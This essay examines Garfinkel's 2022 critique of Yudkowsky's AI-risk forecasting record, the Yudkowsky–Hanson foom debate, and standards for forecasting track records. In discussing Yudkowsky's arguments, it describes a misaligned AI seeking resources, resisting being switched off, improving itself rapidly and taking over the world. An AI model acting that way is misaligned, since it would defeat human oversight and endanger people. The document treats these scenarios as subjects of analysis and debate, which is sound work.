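# Yudkowsky's "few deep insights" view of AGI and Garfinkel's critique of his track record

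## Garfinkel's 2022 post and its six examples

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher who has worked on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) for more than twenty years. He worries mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of the cognitive work that people can. He thinks such a system could easily be "misaligned", meaning it would pursue goals its makers never intended, and that it would then kill everyone. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did more than anyone else to develop and spread the case that AI could end humanity. Many of his readers belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers.

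In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, asked how much those readers should rely on Yudkowsky's judgement. The post is about credences, the probabilities that people assign to claims, and deference, which means moving one's beliefs or actions toward another person's view because that person holds it. A reader who becomes more worried on learning how worried Yudkowsky is has deferred to him, while one who becomes more worried by following his arguments has not.

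### The occasion and the thesis

In April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay, usually called "Death with Dignity", on LessWrong, the forum he had founded. Garfinkel took its message to be that misaligned AI has a virtually 100% chance of killing everyone, so the most anyone can hope for is to die with dignity. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, objected that this summary sounds like giving up, and that Yudkowsky meant the reverse. In the essay, people earn dignity by raising the log odds of survival, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of survival. On that scale, raising the chance from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 counts for about as much as raising it from 1% to 2%, so someone who is nearly sure of failure still has plenty to do.

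Garfinkel published his post on the Effective Altruism Forum on 19 June 2022. He feared that if people assigned too high a probability to doom, funders would neglect other risks, people in the community would become anxious, and the group would look irrational or cultish to outsiders. He later explained that "Death with Dignity" had seemed to him to contain little argument, so the strong reaction to it looked to him like deference. Bensinger replied that Yudkowsky had published hundreds of thousands of words on the difficulty of alignment in the preceding months and years. This is true, but another commenter doubted that many of the people who shared Yudkowsky's views had read that work. The reaction to the essay seems to be weak evidence for or against deference.

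The thesis is narrower than a reader might expect from the quarrel it started. On estimates of AI risk specifically, people should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to any other smart person who has thought about the subject at length. Garfinkel didn't tell anyone to ignore him. He recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments, and noted that Yudkowsky himself doesn't ask for deference and has often warned against too much of it. The examples were there to support two claims: that the track record is "at best fairly mixed", and that Yudkowsky tends to express dramatic views with too much confidence. (Whether those claims, if true, get you to the thesis is a further question.)

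Garfinkel hedged all this heavily. He called the examples cherry-picked and said that a full survey would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He had not fully read some of the works he summarised, or had not read them recently, and Yudkowsky had not had time to check the draft, so he put the chance that he would want to correct something at about 50%. He made no claims for his own record as a forecaster. He put the existential risk from misaligned AI this century, meaning extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, at a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he described as still extremely high.

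### Nanotechnology by 2010

The oldest example concerns molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. In an essay he last updated around 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive "no later than 2010", a few years sooner than the engineer Eric Drexler, the leading authority on the idea, was then predicting. Yudkowsky thought deliberate misuse was virtually certain. He believed civilisation had only two stable end points, creating a superintelligence or wiping itself out, so the superintelligence had to come before nanotechnology. As Garfinkel understood the history, this argument was a substantial part of why the Singularity Institute was founded, and the institute at first intended to build AGI itself.

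Bensinger conceded the error about timing and contested much of the rest. He pointed out that Yudkowsky wrote most of the essay at 17 and added the guess about 2010 at around 20. A November 1996 mailing-list message, *Nanotechnology*, fits the early date, since it directs readers to "Staring Into The Singularity", apparently the same essay. The essay's wording is less certain than the quotation in Garfinkel's post suggests. In Garfinkel's version Drexler predicts 2013, while Bensinger's version gives 2015 "as of '95". A third commenter could not find the 2010 guess in the linked copy and suspected an edit between 2001 and 2004.

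Bensinger also thought the phrase about misuse was ambiguous. It could mean that somebody would almost certainly use nanotechnology to destroy humanity, or only that somebody would almost certainly misuse it in some way, which is much easier to defend. I think most readers would agree that the surrounding text, with its two end points, favors the first reading. The technology did not arrive on schedule, so the date was wrong and neither reading was tested. Bensinger accepted the missed date as fair evidence that Yudkowsky's technology forecasts run early, and said that copying part of the mistake from Drexler would be no excuse. Whether a forecast made at that age should count against its author two decades later is a separate question.

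### AGI from his own team

The second example is a more direct precedent for Yudkowsky's later views about AI. In 2001 the Singularity Institute's best guess was that its own "final-stage AI" would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity*, written in 2000 and last revised in April 2001, likewise set 2010 as the target for completing a self-improving AI, with 2005 preferable. He was careful to call this an "interventionist timeline", a description of how to change the future rather than a projection of it. The institute's best guess was a failed forecast, but Yudkowsky's missed target wasn't quite one.

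Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, quoted the sentence Garfinkel had left out, in which the institute said right after the dates that "this is only a guess, and heavily contingent on funding levels". Habryka read the range as something like a 70% confidence interval, and didn't think it was crazy in 2000 to expect AGI by 2020. Bensinger agreed that the original was more hedged than Garfinkel's summary, but still thought it was foreseeably overconfident. He objected less to the dates than to the word "our". In 2001, someone could reasonably have given AGI by 2020 a fair chance but given one small institute's first, unvetted design almost no chance of getting there, and the hedge doesn't help much with that part of the claim.

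Garfinkel also cited some of the technical work from those years as evidence that Yudkowsky overrated his own insights. This work included Flare, a programming language that the institute wanted for writing "seed AI", meaning an AI able to improve its own code. Whoever wrote the documentation in 2001 (Garfinkel wasn't sure that it was Yudkowsky) promised that Flare would solve problems no other language realistically could. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who had followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003, remembered that the premise seemed ludicrous to him at the time and that practically no effort went into the language. The boastful documentation is therefore the only evidence that Flare provides.

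Yudkowsky wrote "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" in 2002 as a theory of how the parts of a general mind fit together. By 2005 at the latest, he was telling prospective colleagues that a deeper successor to the theory might let the project get by with fewer people, if they were brilliant. Garfinkel admitted that he had not properly read the paper. His case rested on the fact that no line of work leading toward AGI grew out of it.

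Gwern thought it a mistake to call the paper wrong merely because AI took another route, deep learning, in which developers train large neural networks on data instead of writing out a design for a mind. He said that Yudkowsky had never denied that such methods could work, but had said they would be extremely dangerous when they did and very hard to make safe. Gwern thought that this had held up. That may be true, but the prediction at issue was that this body of theory would put AGI within reach of a handful of people, and nothing in the two decades since supports it. According to his website, Yudkowsky no longer considers the paper's theory useful for building an AI from scratch, though he still thinks it a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved.

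### The disputable examples

Garfinkel regarded the forecasts about nanotechnology and the institute's own AGI as "fairly clearcut" misses. His third example is Yudkowsky's position, in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, that a small team with a few deep insights and little computing power could build an AI that would rapidly improve itself and take over the world. Garfinkel classed this prediction as "somewhat disputable". In his view it had not yet failed, but the previous decade of AI progress made it look very likely to fail.

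Garfinkel put Yudkowsky's early arguments for AI risk under the same heading. Yudkowsky recalls that his credence in doom in the early 2010s was around 50%, but Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's public writing made the arguments sound tight enough to justify very high credences, even though they had serious gaps. Garfinkel had already discussed most of those gaps in a podcast interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (2020), by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris. The most relevant one here was that the arguments relied on a fast takeoff, in which AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it so quickly that the first system to do so could overpower everyone else. Garfinkel argued that if this assumption lacked support, so did a very high credence in catastrophe, even if someone could later build a strong case without it.

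Habryka replied that he couldn't recall anyone making fast takeoff a necessary premise, and that it hardly matters to the basic argument whether the transition takes one week or four years. Garfinkel responded by citing two texts. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom spends two chapters on fast takeoff and its consequences before discussing what an AI might want. In a 2016 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, Yudkowsky listed "rapid capability gain and large capability differences" as one step of his argument.

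Yudkowsky's wording of that step is looser than Garfinkel's criticism required, as Garfinkel partly admitted. It covers AIs that gain ability very rapidly, AIs that end up far more capable than people, or some mixture of the two, so a slow route to a large gap would satisfy it. Habryka then granted that a takeoff lasting between a week and ten years was a core premise, which left him and Garfinkel disagreeing about how short a takeoff must be to count as fast. Garfinkel later restated his complaint in a form that is easier to defend. He argued that nobody in the early or mid-2000s had grounds for a very high credence in fast takeoff, because its proponents had not yet dealt with several obvious counterarguments. That is a judgement about the quality of the arguments and, as Garfinkel acknowledged in the post, a reader who finds them better than he did will see no error to count.

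One of Garfinkel's examples concerns coherence arguments. Suppose that someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny for each swap to the thing she prefers. A trader can take three pennies from her and leave her holding what she started with. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences among gambles avoid this and a few other faults behaves as if it had a utility function, which gives each outcome a numerical score, and preferred one gamble to another exactly when its expected score was higher. Yudkowsky used an argument of this type at the start of an introductory talk on AI risk in 2016. Listeners could easily have concluded that a very intelligent AI will avoid such faults and will therefore look to us like a maximiser of some utility function. On this reasoning, it will seek resources and resist being switched off, since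 those help with almost any goal, and we will die as a result.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had criticised this chain of reasoning in an earlier post, pointing out that the theorem puts no limit on what the utility function rewards. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a function that gives a score of 1 to its exact sequence of twitches and 0 to everything else, and it has no use for resources. Garfinkel agreed with the objection and cited Yudkowsky's reliance on coherence as another case of overrating an argument.

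Shah then commented that his objection was narrower than that. He rejected the chain above, and thought that nearly anyone who spent an hour on his post would too. But he described a second argument that uses coherence. Getting things done usually involves having beliefs about the world and, separately, goals. People will build AIs to get things done, so the AIs will probably have goals, which might be bad ones. Shah had some sympathy for this version, though far less than he took Yudkowsky to have. He thought that the 2016 talk would lead most listeners to the first version, and said that similar rhetoric had once misled him. He also thought that someone who had the second version in mind might give such a talk if they left out the nuance. Habryka, who had spent more than five hours looking into the matter, took a firmer view. He said that the misunderstanding was common, but that he had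 found no sign that Yudkowsky or anyone else at MIRI had argued for it.

Garfinkel updated the post with a link to Shah's clarification. In his later reflections, he said he would add more caveats to the coherence example or leave it out, and that after more thought he might well remove it. It is the weakest of the six examples because it shows, at most, that Yudkowsky explained himself badly to an audience.

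### Acknowledging past errors

The last example, which Garfinkel called "somewhat meta", is about how Yudkowsky responded to the earlier misses. As far as Garfinkel knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken them into account, and he still wrote as though he thought highly of his own forecasting. Garfinkel knew that Yudkowsky had disowned his early work and written about his early mistakes. But from memory and a quick skim, Garfinkel thought those writings were about why Yudkowsky took so long to see that an AGI might be dangerous.

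Bensinger pointed to a series of Yudkowsky's essays, about 20,000 words in all, with titles such as "My Childhood Death Spiral", "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth" and "The Magnitude of His Own Folly", and asked which mistake he still had to write about. Habryka pointed out that in the disputable examples, Yudkowsky still believes what he said about takeoff and coherence, so a critic may say that he is wrong but can't also blame him for not admitting errors he doesn't think he made.

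For either of the two clear misses, nanotechnology and the early AI dates, Garfinkel asked for a passage where Yudkowsky says he was wrong and explains what he learned from it for his forecasts about AI. A commenter found one that comes close. In an imaginary dialogue from late 2021, half a year before Garfinkel's post, Yudkowsky brings up "a certain teenaged futurist", meaning himself, who in 1999 expected a self-improving AI to take off in 2020 and a nanotechnological war before 2015. He treats the forecasts as plainly wrong and mentions what he had not yet learned in 1999, including the research on cognitive biases and the habit of putting probability distributions on forecasts. So Garfinkel's claim that Yudkowsky never publicly acknowledged these errors is false as worded. But the admission is brief and hard to understand without a good deal of context, and in it Yudkowsky doesn't work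 through what the two misses imply for his present confidence that AI will kill everyone.

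## Did deep learning refute the expectation of a few deep insights?

Yudkowsky and Hanson began their debate in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. They argued in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011 and kept writing about the subject until 2013. The collected text runs to 741 pages. Much of it concerns "foom", a very fast rise in one AI system's ability through repeated self-improvement. By "fast" Yudkowsky meant weeks or hours. He expected the resulting system to be so far ahead of everything else that it could soon produce technology that would take people decades to develop. He didn't claim to know which decade this would happen in.

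The passage that Garfinkel quotes in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* comes from the live debate. Yudkowsky said that he and his colleagues tended to picture "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed. An AI team much like the ones of the time finds some deep new insights and combines them with published work. It goes down to its basement and writes an AI that is smart enough to reprogram itself, and an intelligence explosion follows. The scenario contains at least four claims, and some could be right while others are wrong:

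- Insight matters more than compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system.
- Architecture, the basic design of a mind, matters more than content, which was Hanson's word for the accumulated knowledge a system holds.
- A small team is enough.
- The jump in ability is abrupt and local, so one project leaves the rest of the world behind.

### What the two men expected

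*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the debate written about fifteen years after it began, collects the passages where the two took definite positions. Yudkowsky's boldest claim was his rough estimate that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even one from 1996. But he couldn't rule out that a large agency would run its AI project on huge amounts of hardware from the start. He said at one point that about ten insights were still missing, and at another that one or two important ones might be enough.

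Hanson agreed that machine intelligence would make the economy grow much faster, but he expected many AIs and their owners to improve together while trading with each other. He thought that powerful insights into architecture are rare, and that most useful tools need thousands of small improvements from a large community of builders and users. He expected future superintelligences to owe their abilities mainly to vast amounts of content and computing power. To illustrate the value of content, he imagined leaving a group of people with somewhat better brains alone in a forest. The rest of us would still outcompete them because we would have what earlier generations had worked out.

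This belief in content led Hanson to his worst forecast. In the Cyc project, staff enter facts about the world by hand, in a form that a logic program can reason with. Hanson thought that its creator, Douglas Lenat, had rightly concluded from his earlier work that AIs learn slowly because they know so little, and that people should therefore code knowledge into them until they can read and learn for themselves. Yudkowsky thought that Cyc understood almost nothing. He suggested replacing all the English names in such a system with random strings and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play as before, but Cyc would have little left beyond some simple mathematics.

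Yudkowsky was plainly right about this. Zack M. Davis, in a comment on Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), quoted Hanson's prediction that AIs able to use Cyc would be feasible well before AIs able to use random human writings. Hanson had also dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of building human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Large language models learn from huge amounts of ordinary text and don't need Cyc. By 2011 Hanson had partly conceded, allowing that Cyc might contain too little information or store it in the wrong format.

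### Twenty orders of magnitude

In the debate, Hanson pressed Yudkowsky on the size of the jump and raised the figure of twenty orders of magnitude in a week, a factor of 10^20. Garfinkel writes in his post that Yudkowsky suggested economic output could at least plausibly grow by that much in little more than a week.

In a reply that Garfinkel quotes in a footnote, Yudkowsky first said that the figure didn't sound right, except for the tail end after the AI had nanotechnology. He suggested that the AI would take some number of years to reach a critical point, improve by two to six orders of magnitude between then and getting nanotechnology, and improve by some more orders of magnitude after that. In the quoted reply, he doesn't say how long the later stages would take or make clear whether he is measuring output or ability. So Garfinkel's main text makes him sound more definite than he was.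 Garfinkel adds that even ten orders of magnitude, with a lag, would be a very extreme prediction, which seems fair.

### The four supports

An extreme prediction needs strong arguments, and Garfinkel thought the four main ones he found in the debate were weak. The easiest to check is based on the size of the human genome, which has about 3 billion base pairs. Each pair can take four forms, so it carries 2 bits. The total is about 6 billion bits, or 750 million bytes, so the genetic instructions for a person, including the brain, fit in less than a gigabyte. At 75 bytes a line, this is about 10 million lines of code, the figure Garfinkel uses. He found it quite plausible that a program of that length could, in principle, train a system to do anything a given person can do.

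But a short program can take a very long time to run. A few lines of code can try every possible 100-bit password, but there are 2^100 of these, about 1.3 × 10^30, and a machine that tested a billion billion per second would need some 40,000 years. The genome is somewhat similar. An adult brain has on the order of 10^14 connections between neurons. Even at one bit per connection, that is more than 15,000 times what the genome can hold, so most of the detail has to come from growth and years of experience. The genome's size is decent evidence that a mind's architecture can be simple, but as Garfinkel pointed out, compute could still be the main bottleneck.

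Yudkowsky's remark that the brain "just doesn't look all that complicated" compared with a computer operating system has the same weakness. He based it on the principles that neuroscientists and cognitive scientists had worked out, but a system can follow simple principles and still need a vast number of parts.

Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees can't show whether design, brain size or culture explains why humans do science and chimpanzees don't, because the two species differ in all three. They share most of their architecture, so perhaps a small change in design makes an enormous difference. But human brains are also about four times as large, by the figure in the debate. Yudkowsky thought we could learn very little from the difference in size, because most of the differences between the species were almost certainly algorithmic. Hanson's explanation was that language had let humans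 accumulate content for a million years.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a more gradual takeoff, raised the further problem in a 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky that evolution has no actors who think ahead. A company that foresaw huge returns from a better design would pay for crude versions first, so the finished version would arrive less suddenly.

The remaining support for the expectation of a few deep insights is that natural selection, a simple algorithm, produced the human mind. But it did so by running for billions of years on an enormous number of organisms. A simple procedure combined with that much search resembles deep learning much more than a small project on 2008 hardware.

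### Insight against compute

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judges each prediction by whose followers later events would have surprised more, and it finds that on compute, Yudkowsky's followers would clearly have been more surprised. People usually date the deep learning revolution to AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Its main techniques already existed, but its makers wrote their code to run on graphics chips, which let them train a far bigger network than they otherwise could have, in about a week. From 2012 to 2020, the compute used in training runs doubled roughly every six months, growing by a factor of tens of thousands.

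Algorithms also improved, though commenters on the review disagreed about how much. One cited an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improved by a factor of 44 over the same eight years, with AlexNet as the baseline. Another objected that this was an improvement on one specific measure and shouldn't be taken as general progress in software. A third cited figures for computer vision, where compute grew about fourfold a year while better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of between 1.3 and 10 a year. That range is wide enough that either factor could have contributed more. But even a tenfold yearly gain from algorithms wouldn't make the contribution of compute close to negligible, as Yudkowsky's scenario required.

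The best defence of insight in that discussion was a thought experiment about sending things back to 2008. The commenter guessed that researchers given today's chips would still need many years to reach GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, while researchers given the recipe for a small working language model could probably get it running in under a year. The reviewer agreed that the recipe would probably help more, but asked what important result had ever worked without large amounts of compute. The thought experiment is a good argument that insight was scarce, but it does little to support the claim about desktops, because the researchers in 2008 would still have to build a supercomputer from the chips they had or order special ones.

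In a discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky accepted that many of the interesting recent results had come from huge compute, but he attributed this to researchers' cognitive limitations rather than to a basic fact about computer science. He may be right, since nobody has shown that a 2008 desktop couldn't run a human-level mind if someone clever enough wrote the program. But the basement scenario was a forecast of how ordinary researchers would actually build such a mind, so it had to account for their limitations.

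### Architecture against content

In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Gwern was amazed that anyone could think the same decade strongly vindicated Hanson. He wrote that a few dozen lines of code now specify a simple, general architecture that solves problems in many fields and absorbs whole subfields as minor variants, whereas Hanson had advocated small models that experts would build separately for each problem. Gwern seems right on this important point. But his description also includes orders of magnitude more compute, which the basement lacked.

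Garfinkel replied that he mostly didn't want to defend Hanson's performance. He granted that Hanson had been wrong about Cyc and too keen on lots of different modules. But he defended Hanson's more abstract view that compute and content, which Garfinkel reads as data, are centrally important. He also thought the arguments for the basement scenario had never been strong enough to justify much confidence.

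How much credit Hanson deserves for emphasizing content depends on how literally one takes him. Language models learn from a significant fraction of everything people have written, and Google's paper on its PaLM 2 model lists 18 authors for the data, more than for the architecture. Hanson considered content essential, but he wanted people to code the knowledge by hand and had called the method developers ended up using a fantasy.

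Yudkowsky claimed a win on content in 2017, after DeepMind released AlphaGo Zero, a program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go without studying any human games. He argued that three days of machine learning had replaced centuries of human knowledge about Go. Hanson replied that this was very weak evidence, because his view had always allowed narrow tools to make quick progress without content. Go is also unusually well suited to this kind of learning, since a program can play against itself any number of times and the rules determine who won. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a video game in which players can't see everything, needed human games to get started. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judges that neither man won on content.

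### The small team and its lead

In a 2022 comment on Jotto999's post, Christiano wrote that AI projects had become billion-dollar efforts, and that the idea of nine people taking over the world with AI looked, if anything, crazier than at the time of the debate. Habryka objected that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and maybe 60 when it released GPT-3. Christiano thought that probably fewer than ten of them had worked on each model, but that neither model came close to taking over the world and newer projects were larger.

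Ten months later Davis counted 290 names on OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4. Habryka accepted this as counterevidence and said he had become less confident in small teams over the past year, though he still expected many small groups to stay within about twelve months of the frontier. He also thought AI coding tools had just reached the stage where a well-organised small team might plausibly destroy the large incumbents. AI has since taken on a growing share of the programming and research at the leading laboratories, which are themselves large incumbents.

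A local jump also requires that rivals can't easily copy what made it possible. Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay within the project that made them, because every AI project he saw had its own architecture and he thought neither knowledge nor design changes would pass easily between them. Hanson thought this variety was a sign of an immature technology, and that AI architectures would converge as car designs had. They did converge, and most developers now use the transformer, a type of neural network that works for text, images and speech. An improvement to the transformer in one field therefore tends to help in the others.

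The reviewer therefore gave Hanson the points about sharing designs and sharing what an AI has learned. The second decision is more doubtful. Commenters pointed out that labs mostly train each large language model from scratch, and that averaging the weights of two models works only if they had the same starting point and early training.

Gwern's argument about short code counts against Yudkowsky's view on this point. Gwern noted that rivals have followed breakthroughs quickly because anyone who hears the idea behind one already knows most of it. He thought this made a race among several powerful AIs look more likely than a single runaway winner, and he didn't find that reassuring.

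### Whether the jump will be abrupt

Christiano expects much of what Yudkowsky described to happen, but over years instead of months, and with huge amounts of compute whose suppliers take a share of the proceeds. In the thread under Jotto999's post, he wrote that people were now mostly discussing whether a $10 trillion company could grow explosively to $300 trillion, his stand-in for "as big as the world". Habryka didn't expect such a company to exist before humanity went extinct. He thought an AI might kill nearly everyone with a cheap bioweapon without ever producing much. Christiano answered that Yudkowsky had talked very specifically about an AI that would build more than the rest of the world combined. Habryka's scenario may be more worrying, but it is a different prediction from Yudkowsky's.

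Taking the disagreements of 2008 together, Christiano thought that Yudkowsky's view seemed better than Hanson's. People have sometimes misreported this verdict. Habryka first cited Christiano as finding Hanson's predictions particularly bad, then added a correction that Christiano thought Hanson came away looking better on discontinuity and competition. Christiano did think Hanson's view on timelines was crazy. Hanson had asked researchers how far their fields had come toward human-level ability in the past twenty years, and based a timeline of about 300 years on their answers. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had put progress on reasoning by analogy at 5%. When Christiano gave an OpenAI model ten letter puzzles of the kind used in her work, it got nine right.

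Garfinkel's complaint about early confidence in fast takeoff doesn't depend on how takeoff eventually goes. Bensinger rejected the complaint because he thought two familiar observations had always been enough to justify that confidence: general intelligence has been enormously powerful and widely applicable, and human thinking is full of flaws. Garfinkel had already partly addressed this in a footnote, where he mostly agreed that an AI could improve massively on the human mind but saw no strong implications for whether progress would be sudden, local or compute-heavy. That seems like the right answer to Bensinger too, since his observations show that AI has a lot of room to surpass human ability, which it could also do slowly.

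### Yudkowsky's own account

Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have replied directly to Garfinkel's post. He had already given his view of the debate in conversations from 2021, where he said that reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than his own was. He was unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needs before it begins to generalise, and by how fast such systems improve with more compute. He also recalled telling Hanson that humans design cars without a special part of the brain for it, which hinted that intelligence could be general.

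*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that a search of the text for the point about cars didn't find it. Yudkowsky did say something close to it in the debate: an AI able to replace a human in biology research would also be able to learn many other jobs. His claim to have beaten Hanson on generality holds up reasonably well. But he was placing reality on a single line between Hanson and himself, which combines several separate questions. If more compute improves AI faster than he expected, that supports Hanson's side.

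In the same conversations, Yudkowsky gave up part of the basement story. He could now imagine people scaling a system up to human level or somewhat beyond without the recursive self-improvement he had once thought necessary for fast gains. He also found it more plausible that AI would stay for a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence before a foom began. His revised view still includes a foom, but it comes later and starts from a much more capable system.

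This makes the expectation hard to test. In 2021, Yudkowsky described his own story as business as usual until the world starts to end sharply, and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly. Both stories allow trends to continue for now, so a decade of fairly steady progress is only weak evidence for one over the other. Christiano thought the two views should still differ on some nearer-term questions, such as how often measurable trends break, and offered to bet on them.

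## What counts as a forecasting track record

Yudkowsky wrote that Christiano didn't need to bet against him to start producing a track record, and could just say what he thought was bold and predictable about the next five years. In the May 2022 post on forecasting records, Jotto999 quoted this advice and objected that Yudkowsky had no meaningful record of his own.

### The strict standard

Jotto999 imagined a financial pundit who keeps warning that a recession may be coming, adds that nobody can predict when, and takes credit every time the market falls. The pundit can't lose, because he never says what would count as a miss. To exclude this, Jotto999 set four requirements:

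- The forecaster registers the predictions in advance.
- The predictions are so unambiguous that people agree on whether the event happened.
- They include probabilities or other numbers, so that others can check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted things happen.
- There are enough of them to rule out a fluke or cherry-picking.

Most talk about AGI fails the second requirement. Jotto999 thought that several effective altruists he had heard were confusing a dramatic picture of AGI with a definition. They had said that AGI forecasts carry no risk of ambiguity, since everyone will know AGI when it comes. Even the AGI question on Metaculus, a website that scores its users' probability forecasts, was so ambiguous that it might never have resolved.

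The 2008 debate doesn't count as a forecasting track record either. Yudkowsky claimed that history had borne him out better than Hanson, and Jotto999 called this an opinion formed after the fact. Davis agreed in a comment on Jotto999's post, writing that explaining why your view is "less surprised" by events is not much harder than rationalising the view in the first place. That is a fair warning about any verdict on the debate based on whose followers should be more surprised. After a long argument with Habryka about team sizes, Christiano concluded that such discussions were fairly unproductive and mostly showed why people should make actual predictions.

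### The boast and the missing dates

Jotto999 was reacting in part to two tweets in which Yudkowsky mocked Metaculus. Its forecasters had just moved their date for a weak form of AGI much earlier, after DeepMind released Gato, a single network that could handle language and play games. Yudkowsky wrote that being a slightly better Bayesian (someone who revises probabilities correctly as evidence comes in) means watching others update "in excruciatingly predictable directions" that you jumped ahead of six years earlier. He added that he hadn't updated on the news. Jotto999 replied that anyone who claims to be more accurate than Metaculus can submit their own forecast there, especially on the subject they consider the most important of the era.

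Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, thought the original post was unfair because it said Yudkowsky had "claimed" a great forecasting track record, and the quotations didn't show him claiming one. Jotto999 changed the word to "implied". Kokotajlo thought Yudkowsky was right about Gato, which combined components that researchers had already published. He also said that his own forecasts about AGI were better than the typical Metaculus forecast, but that he wouldn't claim a better track record, because he barely had one. This distinction seems right, since someone can be more accurate than a rival without having a record that would prove it to others.

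David Johnston, one of the forecasters Yudkowsky was mocking, had forecast 2034 when the Metaculus community's date was 2042, and he moved to 2026 after Gato. He explained that he had mainly doubted whether anyone would bother to combine those particular tasks in one system. So someone who had expected fast AI progress for years could still have learned something from Gato about this question. A drawback of precise questions is that the answer may depend on details that have little to do with what people wanted to know.

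Yudkowsky has given reasons for not naming dates. In a passage that Jotto999 quotes, he calls naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity" and says he fears that his stated probabilities would be "stupider" than his intuitions. He also worries that thinking about AGI timelines is bad for people's mental health. He concedes that his behaviour seems to reveal a probability distribution for AGI's arrival with a median well before 2050.

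Jotto999 answered that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, as the psychologist Philip Tetlock found in his research on forecasters, and that nobody can know whether their intuitions are good without testing them. The point about mental health did not persuade him, because Yudkowsky had been telling people for years that they were doomed. Naming a year seems unlikely to make that message much more upsetting.

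Some of Yudkowsky's defenders say that short-term questions can't show how good someone's long-term judgement is. Jotto999 asked them to compare people who are well calibrated on three-year questions about AI with people who aren't. Both groups may do no better than chance over thirty years, but if anyone does better, he expects it to be someone from the first group. That's plausible, though he offered no data for it.

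The lack of clear numbers is also a problem for people who want to take Yudkowsky seriously. In the comments on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, people who knew his work well couldn't agree on his probability of doom. One used 99.99%, which he had heard second-hand. Another guessed about 95%, because he thought the higher figure was Yudkowsky's estimate "without miracles", which assumes that none of Yudkowsky's claims is too pessimistic. A third inferred 96–98% from an anonymous survey, and Bensinger pointed out that only five MIRI researchers had answered it.

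Ngo also suggested that Yudkowsky may be stating his inside view, meaning what his own model of the problem implies, while other people state what they believe after allowing for the chance that their critics are right. He would then sound less calibrated than they do even if his model were just as good.

### Bensinger's charge of a double standard

Yudkowsky said, based on qualitative predictions, that he, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had a good track record. Jotto999 objected that the phrase should be reserved for things like Metaculus forecasts. When Garfinkel's post came out a month later, Jotto999 retweeted it, although its examples were just as qualitative. Bensinger called this an isolated demand for rigour, meaning a strict standard that someone applies only to claims they dislike.

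Bensinger also thought the narrow definition was odd. Linus Pauling did great work in chemistry and later made bad arguments for taking huge doses of vitamin C. Under that definition, neither belongs to Pauling's track record, because neither consists of probabilities assigned to future events. Bensinger could accept that usage if people applied it consistently, but then a track record would be only a small part of the evidence about whether to trust someone.

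Jotto999 agreed that Garfinkel's post doesn't provide a forecasting record either. But if critics could use only scorable predictions, they could never question a pundit who avoids making any. He thought it was reasonable to point to statements that look wrong when the person who made them has no record but suggests they have been anticipating events well. He would have been more sympathetic to the complaint about one-sidedness if Yudkowsky, or the community, had been less sure of Yudkowsky's forecasts. He described the evidence as a spectrum from loose statements to a long series of scored forecasts, with bets in between.

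This answer is good but limited. A few qualitative misses can rebut the claim that Yudkowsky is exceptionally accurate, but they can't show that he is exceptionally inaccurate. Garfinkel later came close to claiming that he is when he wrote of "a substantial bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions". Bensinger found Jotto999's explanation much more defensible than the original post, but still thought people were switching between two meanings of "track record".

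They also disagreed about how much proper forecasts would add. Bensinger wished that everyone in the debates around 2010 had given probabilities, since "unlikely" could mean 30%, 5% or 0.1%. But he guessed that a hundred forecasts about narrow AI benchmarks would supply 1% to 10% of the evidence about how well someone reasons about AGI, and that the rest would come mostly from the quality of their arguments. He made an exception for anyone who could predict progress in machine learning very well for years, because he and Yudkowsky think this is hard and don't expect to manage it themselves.

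Yudkowsky's view that progress is so hard to predict seems to conflict with his tweets mocking forecasters for changing their minds in predictable directions. The two positions can be reconciled, since a person might foresee the general direction without foreseeing any particular result. But "Metaculus will move its date earlier within three years" is also a forecast, and Yudkowsky could have registered it.

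Even on a loose standard, a prediction counts only if it can eventually be checked against what happens. One commenter under Garfinkel's post wanted to add Yudkowsky's 2008 insistence that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is obviously correct. (On this interpretation, every possible outcome of a measurement happens, each in its own branch of reality.) Christiano replied that this wasn't a matter of track record, because nothing had changed since Yudkowsky wrote it and there was nothing objective to check it against. By the same test, two of Garfinkel's six examples, the early risk arguments and the coherence arguments, don't belong in a forecasting record because they are criticisms of Yudkowsky's reasoning.

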